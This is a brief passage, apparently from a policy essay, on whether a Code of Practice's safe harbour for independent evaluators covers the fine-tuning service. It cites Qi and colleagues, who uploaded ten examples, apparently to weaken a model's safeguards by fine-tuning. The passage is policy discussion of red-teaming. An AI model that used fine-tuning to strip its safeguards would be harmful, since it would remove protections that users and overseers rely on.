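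Under the Code, this protection applies to independent evaluators whom signatories have chosen by published criteria. These evaluators get free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, but the Code's list of what they can access doesn't mention the fine-tuning service. Nobody had chosen Qi and colleagues as evaluators when they uploaded their ten examples, so a safe harbour that protected work like theirs would have to cover ordinary customers who keep to the same conditions.
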